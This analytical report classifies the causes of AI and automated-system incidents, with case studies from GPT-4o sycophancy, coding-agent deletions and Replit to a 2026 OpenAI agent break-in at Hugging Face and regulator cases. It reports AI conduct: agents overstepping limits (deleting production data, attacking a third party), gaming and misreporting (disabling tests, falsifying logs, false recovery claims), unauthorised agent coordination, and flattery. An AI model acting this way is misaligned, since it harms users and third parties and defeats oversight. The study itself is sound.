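OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the clearest case of an incident caused by the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, when the company trains such updates, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

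OpenAI knew what it had changed and had an earlier version to go back to. It had also reviewed the update:

- Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No test required before release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk.

OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The incident also involved an operational failure, because OpenAI would probably have stopped the release if it had tested for flattery or given more weight to its testers' doubts. OpenAI admitted that its release notes contained too little information, but the incident was not a record failure, because fuller notes would not have changed what the model had learned.

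The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours. Users had the flattering version for up to five days.

The number of people exposed was very large. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, though not all of them would have used the new version in those few days. There is much less evidence of actual harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied by praising hunger. The reply shows a dangerous weakness but not harm to this user, who was only pretending. Some people with real disorders probably received similar replies, and a count limited to documented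 harm would leave them out.

### Claude's worse answers in 2025 and 2026

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about worse answers. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's status page, dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later described a third. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. The problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

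These were operational failures, and missing or unread records may have contributed to some of them. The routing fault may have continued for weeks because Anthropic's engineers had no easy way to look up which server had answered a bad request. But they may have had that information and mistaken the bad answers for normal variation, in which case better records would not have helped much. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the faults, which fits either explanation.

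A comparable case followed in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Three changes to the product overlapped with weeks of complaints:

| Change | Dates in effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so the agent became forgetful |
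| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic had planned and dated all three changes, and it had tested at least two of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests of the lower reasoning effort had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. According to InfoQ (2026), the word limits had also passed weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found a 3% drop in quality for two models only when it ran a broader set of ablations during the investigation, removing parts of the system to measure their effect. This method is close to the replay test with one element changed, and detecting such a small drop can take many runs.

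The evidence suggests that Anthropic lacked tests more than it lacked records. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the reports were hard to distinguish from normal complaints, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problem. Each change also affected different users at different times. A list of recent changes would have helped the investigators form hypotheses, but they still had to measure small effects.

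In both years, the known harm was mostly poor work and wasted time for users, many of whom were paying. Bad code can do more damage once someone runs it, but the accounts don't document a case. Under a strict definition, neither episode clearly counts as an AI incident. These are the verdicts on all five cases:

| Case | Duration | Record failure | Other operational failure | Model-internal cause |
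|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Under two days | Probably not | Yes | Undecided |
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Probably | Yes | Undecided |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Up to five days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | About a month | Undecided | Yes | No |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | About seven weeks | Probably not | Yes | No |

### Whether companies prefer to blame infrastructure

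Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that had the failures, and they have a reason to blame something other than the model. A company can say when an infrastructure fault ended, but if it admits that training taught its model something harmful, customers may wonder what else the model has learned. xAI blamed unauthorised changes twice and upstream code once. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that users' problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Amazon responded similarly to the Cost Explorer outage.

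Looking at what the repair changed is one way to check such an explanation, because a rollback is a crude replay test. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt as a stopgap but fixed the problem by replacing the model, which supports its account that the fault was in the training. OpenAI is also unlikely to have invented an account that embarrassed it by revealing that managers had released the update despite the testers' doubts.

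Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code problems also holds up fairly well. Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame. The best evidence is that the API, which gives developers the same models without Claude Code's harness, was unaffected. This claim also comes from Anthropic, but thousands of developers use the API and could have contradicted it.

xAI's account of July 2025 is harder to check. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published a new prompt. Because it did all of this at once, an outsider can't tell which change stopped the posts, or whether the model would do the same again with similar instructions. Running the retired instructions on several companies' models would show whether Grok was unusually willing to follow them.

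Model-internal causes contributed to one of the five cases in the table if xAI was right about the model in both of its incidents, and to three if it was wrong in both. The count therefore depends heavily on whether people believe one company's explanation. The sample is also too small and too weighted toward famous incidents to give a rate.

The wish to protect the model is probably a weaker motive in the aggregate studies. Engineers write incident tickets mainly to help their colleagues fix the problem, and Microsoft's employees had little to gain by misclassifying a timeout. Missing categories probably distort those studies' counts more than this motive does.

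Companies may also be reluctant to admit that their records were bad. "We did not know which instructions were live" sounds worse than "misconfiguration", and a regulator might take more interest in it. Public postmortems could therefore overstate operational failures while understating the share that involves bad records.

Even honest reports by operators have another bias. They are best at identifying bad releases and settings, and worst at identifying harmful behaviour that a model has had since its release. Engineers usually write a postmortem when something changes, because they can compare the system before and after. OpenAI investigated in detail when flattery suddenly increased. If a model had flattered its users slightly since its release, there would have been no earlier version to compare it with or roll back to, and probably nobody would have opened an incident.

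## What caused the harm done by AI agents

An AI agent can do damage directly because it acts on its own choices, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if someone acts on it. If the agent's model issues a command to delete a folder, the harness runs it, and the files are lost unless something blocks the deletion or a backup exists. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

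Model mistakes therefore matter more in agent incidents than in the operators' studies, where most failures were crashes and timeouts. The software around the model also matters more, because the harness and permissions determine which bad choices cause damage. Agents will probably increase both the share of incidents with a model-internal cause and the share with an operational failure, mostly by producing more incidents that have both.

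Some evidence suggests that damage spreads further when people delegate more to AI agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, where they tend to work closely with it, and others gave it broader tasks from the command line. When an episode caused damage, it reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so delegation may not be the whole explanation.

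### Deleted, overwritten and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of causes. They collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub, covering 13 harnesses. The reports describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack an agent) and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. A report can have more than one cause, and the model and the harness must both have contributed to the problem in at least 96 of them.

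| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); unfollowed instructions (56); obeying instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147); fixed permissions that did not suit the task (130) |
| User's review | 105 | Actions approved automatically (80); approval requests that did not show what a command would do (31) |

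In a typical wrong action, the agent deletes files that the user asked it to archive. In a typical guardrail failure, a rule stops the agent's built-in tools from deleting a file but doesn't stop the agent from running a delete command itself.

The harness figure is probably too high for this count. It includes permissions that were too strict as well as too loose, because strict ones push users to turn the protection off. One user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Whether the harness was at fault in that case depends on what a competent developer would have built at the time, but Zhong and colleagues compare existing harnesses with a better design of their own.

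One file system shows the agent what each command changed and holds all changes back until the user accepts them. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. The sample is small, but it is decent evidence that a better harness can prevent harm without a better model.

None of the categories covers missing records. The study doesn't measure whether a record could have prevented the damage, but its figures give a rough limit on how often one could have revealed it sooner. Where the reports show when the user noticed, 83% noticed immediately, and a better log could hardly have helped them find out faster. About 10% noticed later and 8% never did, so a missing log of file changes could have let the harm continue unnoticed in at most about 18% of these cases. Such a log would have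 to come from outside the agent, because in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it made false statements about what it had done.

Discovering damage quickly also helps less when the damage is permanent. Among the cases with known recovery outcomes, 40% of the losses were at least partly unrecoverable.

### Harm without an attacker

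Security researchers have mostly studied attacks on agents, such as hidden instructions in a web page. Two larger collections make it possible to check how much of the real harm involved an attacker.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicate reports, and kept realised harm separate from demonstrations:

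| Type of event | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that researchers disclosed to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Most records in the registry describe potential harm. Only 184 involve actual harm, and 87 of those (47%) had no attacker.

Kumar and colleagues also give a range of 27% to 42% for the share of records that involved realised harm, among those where the agent itself took the action. There are 380 such records, and 124 of them (33%) involved realised harm. Whether the agent acted is debatable in 113 of the registry's records, and settling all of those one way or the other moves the 33% down to 27% or up to 42%. The range does not show whether a model or an operator was to blame.

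*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share of harm without an attacker. It covers 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, of which 72 caused harm in the wild. Of those 72, 62 (86%) involved no attacker.

As far as the published rules show, the gap between 47% and 86% comes largely from what each collection leaves out. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, and they count ten attack campaigns separately from harm in the wild. The registry's inclusion of robots and attacks on AI systems doesn't explain the gap. Among its records of generative AI agents that acted themselves, the share of realised harm with no attacker is even lower, at 42% (34 of 81). The 86% is therefore a better guide to how often agents go wrong for ordinary users, but it is too high as a share of all agent harm.

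Either way, the absence of an attacker only rules out one of the five classes of cause. Wang and colleagues did label root causes, and these are the commonest among the 72 incidents:

- Wrong target (23), such as deleting the wrong database.
- Unchecked authority (21), where a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit.
- Goal overreach (10), where the agent left the scope of its task.
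- Instruction disregard (7), where it broke an explicit rule.

"Unchecked authority" is close to an operational failure, and "instruction disregard" is close to a model-internal cause. "Wrong target" could be either. Each incident has only one label, and when a report named several causes, the label is the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deleted the wrong database because someone had given it the live site's password, the count doesn't include the password as a cause. The collection also leaves out incidents caused by the vendor's own infrastructure and incidents where the harm didn't come from an action the agent chose, so it is unlikely to include purely operational failures.

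The labels for attackers are also more reliable than those for causes. Language models assigned both from summaries of the reports. When another model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on the attacker in 66 and on the root cause in only 55. Wang and colleagues also had to correct 76 of the 253 records they first collected, and two contradicted their own sources. One of those two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

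The registry lacks the data needed to identify the missing operational causes. None of its 487 records states which tools the agent had access to, and 390 have no information on whether a safeguard worked. The registry's compilers also work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

### What coding agents did with instructions

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for failures during ordinary programming. They started with 16,586 issues on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, filtered them with language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity. Each failure could have several contributing factors:

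| Contributing factor | Failures | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the task priority over the user's instructions | 244 | 45% |
| Treating sensitive files like any others | 141 | 26% |
| Inventing facts about the system | 136 | 25% |
| Misconfiguring tools or interfaces | 134 | 24% |
| Gaming the measure of success, such as disabling a failing test | 122 | 22% |
| Losing track of earlier context | 105 | 19% |

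Most of these sound like faults in a model, partly because of how the sources were selected. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems and dropped six because their issue pages were mostly about tools and local set-up instead of failures of the underlying model. They then removed set-up errors from the remaining pages. The study can therefore describe model failures, but it can't show how common they are compared with operational ones.

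They attempted that comparison on only 15 cases, from the three most common factors, and judged that the model failed in 9 and the harness in 6. Even if the 15 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the model's share would be about 36% to 80%.

In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent read project notes that were eight days old, concluded from them that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding it. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute this to invented facts and lost context, but the notes were also an outdated record of the system's state. With current notes the agent would probably not have proposed the change, so under this report's tests the case could count as a near harm with a record failure. The agent could also have checked the live code, which makes the model a plausible second cause. Agents rely on written notes much more than human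 engineers do, since they may remember nothing from the last session, and there may be more cases like this among the 105 failures of context.

All these collections contain only events bad enough for someone to report. Tang and colleagues give an idea of how serious problems normally are. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of them the developer lost only effort or trust, and 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. That figure is rough, because the model matched expert labels on severity only 64% of the time, and developers who didn't notice any damage had no reason to object.

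Failure to follow a clear instruction was also the largest cause here, at 36%. In another 27% of cases, the log showed that something had gone wrong but not why. These were ordinary sessions with the full conversation preserved, so the true share of undecided causes is probably much higher among incidents known only from a news story.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose users create and host software in a browser. Wang and colleagues report that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had told the agent many times to do nothing without permission. They also report that the agent's task seemed to need a change to the database, that its development work shared this database with the live site, and that it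 had the credentials to alter it. During the freeze, the agent's commands deleted the production data. Kumar and colleagues add that it ran several consequential commands without anyone approving each one.

The agent then misreported what it had done and falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit had backups, as its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said when he publicly confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the project back. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than the headlines about a destroyed database suggested.

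At least two causes pass the test from the classification scheme. The data would have survived if the agent had obeyed the freeze, and the same commands would have destroyed only test data if the development work had used a separate database. Using a separate database for development is an old and ordinary software precaution that a competent operator can fairly be expected to take, and Replit began introducing this separation automatically after the incident.

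The operational failure is the more certain cause, though the model's behaviour was probably a cause too. Confirming a model-internal cause would require showing that the disobedience persists when everything around the model is right, and nobody has published a replay with the original agent and its original context. The freeze instruction may have dropped out of the model's context, as the instruction did in Summer Yue's case, but Lemkin had repeated the rule many times, which makes that less likely. A separate database would have made the disobedience harmless without preventing it.

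It is unclear whether the incident was also a record failure, because the public accounts don't show whether anyone had written down that development and production shared a database, or whether Lemkin could have found out. The false statement about recovery is a clearer example of what a wrong record can do. If Lemkin had believed it and not tried the rollback, a temporary loss could have become permanent.

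### What OpenAI named as causes of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI blamed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face on both its models and its own operations, and announced remedies for each:

| Cause | Where it lay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to get a high score | Model | Training that grades how a model completed a task, as well as whether it did |
| Persisting at tasks that looked impossible | Model and choice of tasks | Rewards for reporting a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely |
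| Communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals | Model | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Safeguards and monitoring left out of internal tests | Operations | Compulsory monitoring of reasoning when its most capable models use tools in training or tests |
| Flaws in the isolation | Operations | Stronger isolation and continuous security testing |
| Early warnings that did not lead to a response | Operations | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |

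OpenAI traced some of the model's behaviour to training. Rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication both rose during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together on tasks where this was allowed. This is plausible, but the evidence is a trend that OpenAI found afterwards, using monitors it had tuned to look for the behaviour. Nobody has retrained the model without the suspected tasks to see whether the behaviour goes away.

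The choice of test also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Either a model that reports an impossible task and stops or a test without impossible tasks would have avoided the problem.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company changed so many things at once that even a long period without another break-in wouldn't show which change had worked.

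Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR's independent investigation involved three people who spent six days in total at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The training run and the first warning signs occurred weeks earlier, so most of the evidence on both comes from OpenAI.

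### The case for an operations failure, and for misalignment

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, examines the break-in from a security engineer's perspective and finds a familiar kind of failure. People who design environments for hostile software normally assume it will get out at some point and add further barriers to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not do this, although it was testing models' ability to find security flaws. Horatau also points to a missed chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders correctly traced the alarm to the agents, but the engineer on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

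A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees and adds that the agents could alter the record of their own actions. The post calls this a failure of basic security engineering, since nobody should be able to rewrite the log used to audit them. It recommends examining the harness closely before trying to explain the incident by alignment. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, also rejects the idea that the lesson is about AI going rogue, and warns that hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. However, Klonick wrote this in July, before OpenAI had published its findings about training.

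Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, takes the opposite view that the models' conduct was the serious problem, and complains that OpenAI treats it as "mostly prosaic". On this view, a secure test environment would have hidden the problem without solving it, because the models would still have been willing to attack an uninvolved company to pass a test.

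The best evidence that model behaviour contributed to the harm comes from differences between agents in the same environment. OpenAI quotes some agents that saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and refused to take part. Another recognised that the attack was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to. Weak isolation made the break-in possible for all of them, so it can't explain why some joined and others declined. The refusals also show that a model can decline under these conditions, so it is reasonable to expect a well-trained one to do so.

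Horatau claims in the article, more carefully than in its title, that the model and its environment together caused most of what happened, which is probably right. The operations view goes wrong only when it treats the model's behaviour as a fixed fact that engineers have to plan for, because OpenAI could have trained the model differently. The misalignment view has a similar weakness if it treats poor isolation as a minor detail, since developers can't yet train a model so reliably that isolation is unnecessary.

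### Which causes were necessary

Most of the causes that OpenAI named pass the attribution test.

Model behaviour meets both halves of the test for a model-internal cause. The break-in would not have happened if the models had stayed within their tasks. The models also attacked a third party while the system was working as intended, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards in these tests to see what the models could do. The behaviour therefore meets the second half of the test even though it mostly disappeared when OpenAI later added the production harness and system prompt.

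If the test environment had stayed isolated, the models could not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses that the agents used previously unknown flaws, which would normally count in its favour, since a competent operator can't fix a flaw nobody knows about. Horatau replies that good designs allow for unknown flaws. This is a well-established standard in security, so the failure of isolation still counts against OpenAI.

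OpenAI measured a more than hundredfold drop in the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure when production safeguards were in place, but the effect on an attack involving so many agents is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues, summarising METR's findings, report that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and 700 joined the attack. A hundredfold drop in participation would leave about 7 attackers, and one successful agent might have been enough to break in. But with so few agents helping one another, the attack would probably have been smaller or failed, and either outcome would satisfy the test.

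OpenAI found that its existing monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert alone might not have led anyone to stop the tests. One team had already noticed the agents' communication and internet access in late May, and responders let the run continue after the alarm in June. Together, working monitors and a strict rule for responding to alarms would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's new procedure combines the two. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

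The agents' ability to falsify their logs made the investigation harder, but it probably didn't let the harm start, because the monitors that would have read those logs were not running. The lack of a shared record of the agents' unauthorized internet access is more likely to have contributed. One team at OpenAI knew about the access in late May, but the leaders who responded in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. If those leaders had seen a correct record of what the agents could reach, they might well have kept the tests from resuming. However, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's report as showing that the team saw the activity and decided not to report it to their superiors. If so, the problem was more a bad decision than a bad record. It is therefore unclear whether better records would have prevented the harm.

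Hugging Face could also have limited the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replaced credentials, stricter controls on its servers, and alerts that reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The last suggests that its earlier alerts were slower. A coder should note this as a contributing cause but not count it as an operational failure, because Hugging Face was not running the AI system.

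The incident therefore had a model-internal cause and an operational failure, but whether there was also a record failure remains open. The verdicts are the same for the Replit deletion, although the Replit agent lost a customer's data for a short time, while the agents in this incident attacked a company unrelated to their task.

### Other cases of agents exceeding their task

OpenAI's investigation of the break-in also found a smaller case. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. It had first considered whether this was allowed. The agent cheated, but the test left the original accessible and rewarded the copy. If training rewards enough episodes like this, the model can learn to cheat, and an operational failure can become a cause within the model. OpenAI thinks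 this may have contributed to the break-in, because training had reinforced this kind of cheating.

Wang and colleagues also mention an OpenAI agent that accessed Australian government health portals, an incident the government began investigating in September. A flaw specific to one test is a less convincing explanation when agents get into more than one organisation's systems.

Wang and colleagues' collection includes 30 incidents from AI developers' own test environments, probably some of them OpenAI's. The labels on these incidents give a rough idea of what such cases have in common. The main cause was goal overreach in 21, unchecked authority in 5, and a wrong target or fabrication in the other 4. Most of the collection's 27 goal overreach incidents therefore came from developers' test environments.

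We cannot conclude from these incidents that agents overreach mainly in tests, because overreach is also easier to detect there. Developers set difficult tasks in tests and often reduce the safeguards, which makes overreach more likely, but they also keep full transcripts and can read the model's reasoning. If an agent did the same thing on a customer's computer, the customer would see a deleted folder and might report that the agent chose the wrong target. The collection includes only incidents in which the agent's own action caused the harm, so these 30 are not evidence that model behaviour causes more harm than bad settings do.

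## What regulators and accident investigators found

Outsiders seldom see a company's logs unless someone can force the company to hand them over, as regulators and accident investigators often can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, says it had to go to court to enforce its demand for information when it investigated the dating site OkCupid for sharing users' photos.

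Regulators' orders and investigators' reports contain details that news stories lack, such as which server still had old code on it, so they are good evidence about individual incidents. They are much weaker evidence about how common each cause is, because regulators can charge a company only with breaking a rule, and many rules require companies to keep records.

### Old code and altered settings

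One of the best-documented failures of operational records involved no learned model. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, later settled with the firm. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains the failure step by step.

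Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. Engineers meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

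Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. It is unlikely that the staff would have removed the code if they had known that only the eighth server had the wrong version.

Knight's loss therefore probably meets the test for a record failure. If someone had compared a list of the code on each server with the intended version, they would have seen the mismatch before the market opened. The SEC found that nobody at Knight realised the server had been missed, but it did not establish whether the firm had such a list. It said a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the losses. There were other operational failures. Knight had no automatic limit on its total exposure, and nobody acted on 97 internal emails mentioning Power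 Peg that were sent before trading began, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

The SEC also charged Knight with a records violation over a different document. Brokers must keep a written description of their risk controls, and Knight's was incomplete and partly wrong. The SEC found that this made Knight's reviews of its controls worse. However, those reviews had not considered whether the router could malfunction, so even a complete and accurate description might not have led anyone to the eighth server. Knight probably does count as a record failure, but not because of this charge. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule on automated market access.

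The SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, describes a case closer to that of an AI system with an unrecorded settings change. Two Sigma uses computer models to forecast prices and decide what to trade. Too many people could write to the database that stored some of the models' parameters, so staff could change those parameters after the firm had approved the models. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma did not address it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, and the firm made investments it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out, and paid $90 million in penalties.

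Routinely comparing the live parameters with the approved ones would probably have exposed the changes much earlier, so this was probably a record failure too. The open access was the more important fault, because restricting who could write to the database would have stopped the changes, while a log would only have revealed them to someone who looked. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher with fraud over the changes. If the charges are correct, the incident also counts as human misuse, and someone trying to hide changes might have bypassed a simple log.

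Knight's router followed its code and Two Sigma's models used the parameters they were given, so there is no reason to blame a model in either case. Both firms failed to control changes despite long experience with automated systems and a strong financial reason to do so, which suggests that companies deploying AI agents for the first time will make similar mistakes.

### Face matches that nobody checked

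The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system compared camera images of visitors with a database of "persons of interest" and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. The FTC (2023) alleged that thousands of these alerts were wrong. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, told them to leave, searched them or called the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

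According to the FTC, Rite Aid never tested the accuracy of the technology from either of its two vendors, both of which disclaimed in writing any responsibility for accuracy. Rite Aid had standards for the photos in its database but regularly added blurry or badly lit images that didn't meet them. Alerts generally did not show employees the system's confidence score for the match.

The way Rite Aid used its database also mattered. A single photo generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, so the system was evidently comparing visitors with people who had been added far away. This multiplies mistakes, even for an accurate model. If each comparison has a small probability $p$ of a false match and the database holds $n$ photos, the chance that an innocent visitor triggers at least one false alert is about

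$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million. About 2% of innocent visitors would trigger an alert with 20,000 photos, compared with 0.02% with 200 photos of local suspects. Limiting each store to local photos could therefore have cut false alerts about a hundredfold without changing the model.

It is unclear how much the model itself contributed. The FTC alleged that matches had lower confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and that many face-recognition systems make more mistakes with these groups. A model trained mostly on white faces could produce this pattern, but poor photos could also contribute. Nobody tested this by repeating the comparisons with photos that met Rite Aid's own standards.

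Poor records probably let some of the harm continue. Rite Aid's first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second let employees record this, but they entered no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The FTC argued that Rite Aid therefore could not assess how accurate the system was in use.

One of the FTC's examples suggests that more complete records might not have been enough. In May 2020 a Rite Aid store in the Bronx added a photo that generated over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts, or about 30, and every one was "Bad Match". Those outcomes were enough to show that something was wrong, and the locations alone should have raised suspicion, but Rite Aid kept using the photo. An executive had also complained to a vendor about another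 photo that caused "dozens of false alerts" in a day, so the company had some knowledge of the problem.

An alert's outcome shows how well the system worked, though, not how it was set up, so it isn't strictly an operational record. A coder should classify Rite Aid's failure to track outcomes as a monitoring failure, which is another kind of operational failure. Someone using a looser definition of "records" could count it as a record failure.

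The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to keep documents on how it protected personal data, which a 2010 order required. The FTC did not link the missing documents to any false match. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the company agreed not to use facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about the technology, according to ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*.

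### Loan decisions that nobody tested

Earnest, a student-loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The underlying agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes several different faults. Earnest denies the allegations.

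The most serious allegation concerns a model Earnest used to score people who wanted to refinance their student loans. Until September 2017, one of its inputs was the average rate at which borrowers from the applicant's college defaulted. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Testing the model's effect on different groups probably would have helped, but the state alleged Earnest never did this. Better records would not have helped, because Earnest knew it was using this input.

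Whether this counts as a model-internal cause depends on how strictly the term is defined. The unfairness was in the model and persisted when everything around it worked. However, people chose this early model's variables and weights, so the unfairness didn't come from training in the way a language model's behaviour does. The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate earlier lending decisions. A model trained to copy unfair decisions will probably learn to make them, which would clearly be a model-internal cause.

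Missing records may have contributed at this stage. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendation, and Earnest had no standard way to record their reasons. If the developers trained the later model on those decisions, they could not easily have separated sensible exceptions from individual bias. The settlement does not say that the developers used those decisions, so there isn't enough evidence to count this as a record failure.

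Some applicants also received the wrong reason for their refusal. Employees had to pick reasons from a menu that left out some of the variables the model used, so they sometimes chose a listed reason instead of the real one. The false record itself harmed applicants, because they could not tell what had counted against them. But correcting the stated reason would not have changed the loan decision, and a reason for refusal is not a record of how the system was configured.

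The remedy asks for much better records than the allegations do. Earnest must keep an inventory of its lending models that covers:

- the algorithms and data used to train each one
- its parameters
- the dates it was in use
- the results of its fairness tests

It must also keep the inputs and the model's prediction for each application, which would make a replay test possible years later. The requirement is sensible, but the state did not allege that the lack of such an inventory caused the unfair decisions.

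### Models built on data that companies had no right to use

In several cases regulators objected to where a model's training data came from. The FTC has responded by requiring companies to delete the models as well as the data. The law firm Mintz traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data from Facebook users. The settlement covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

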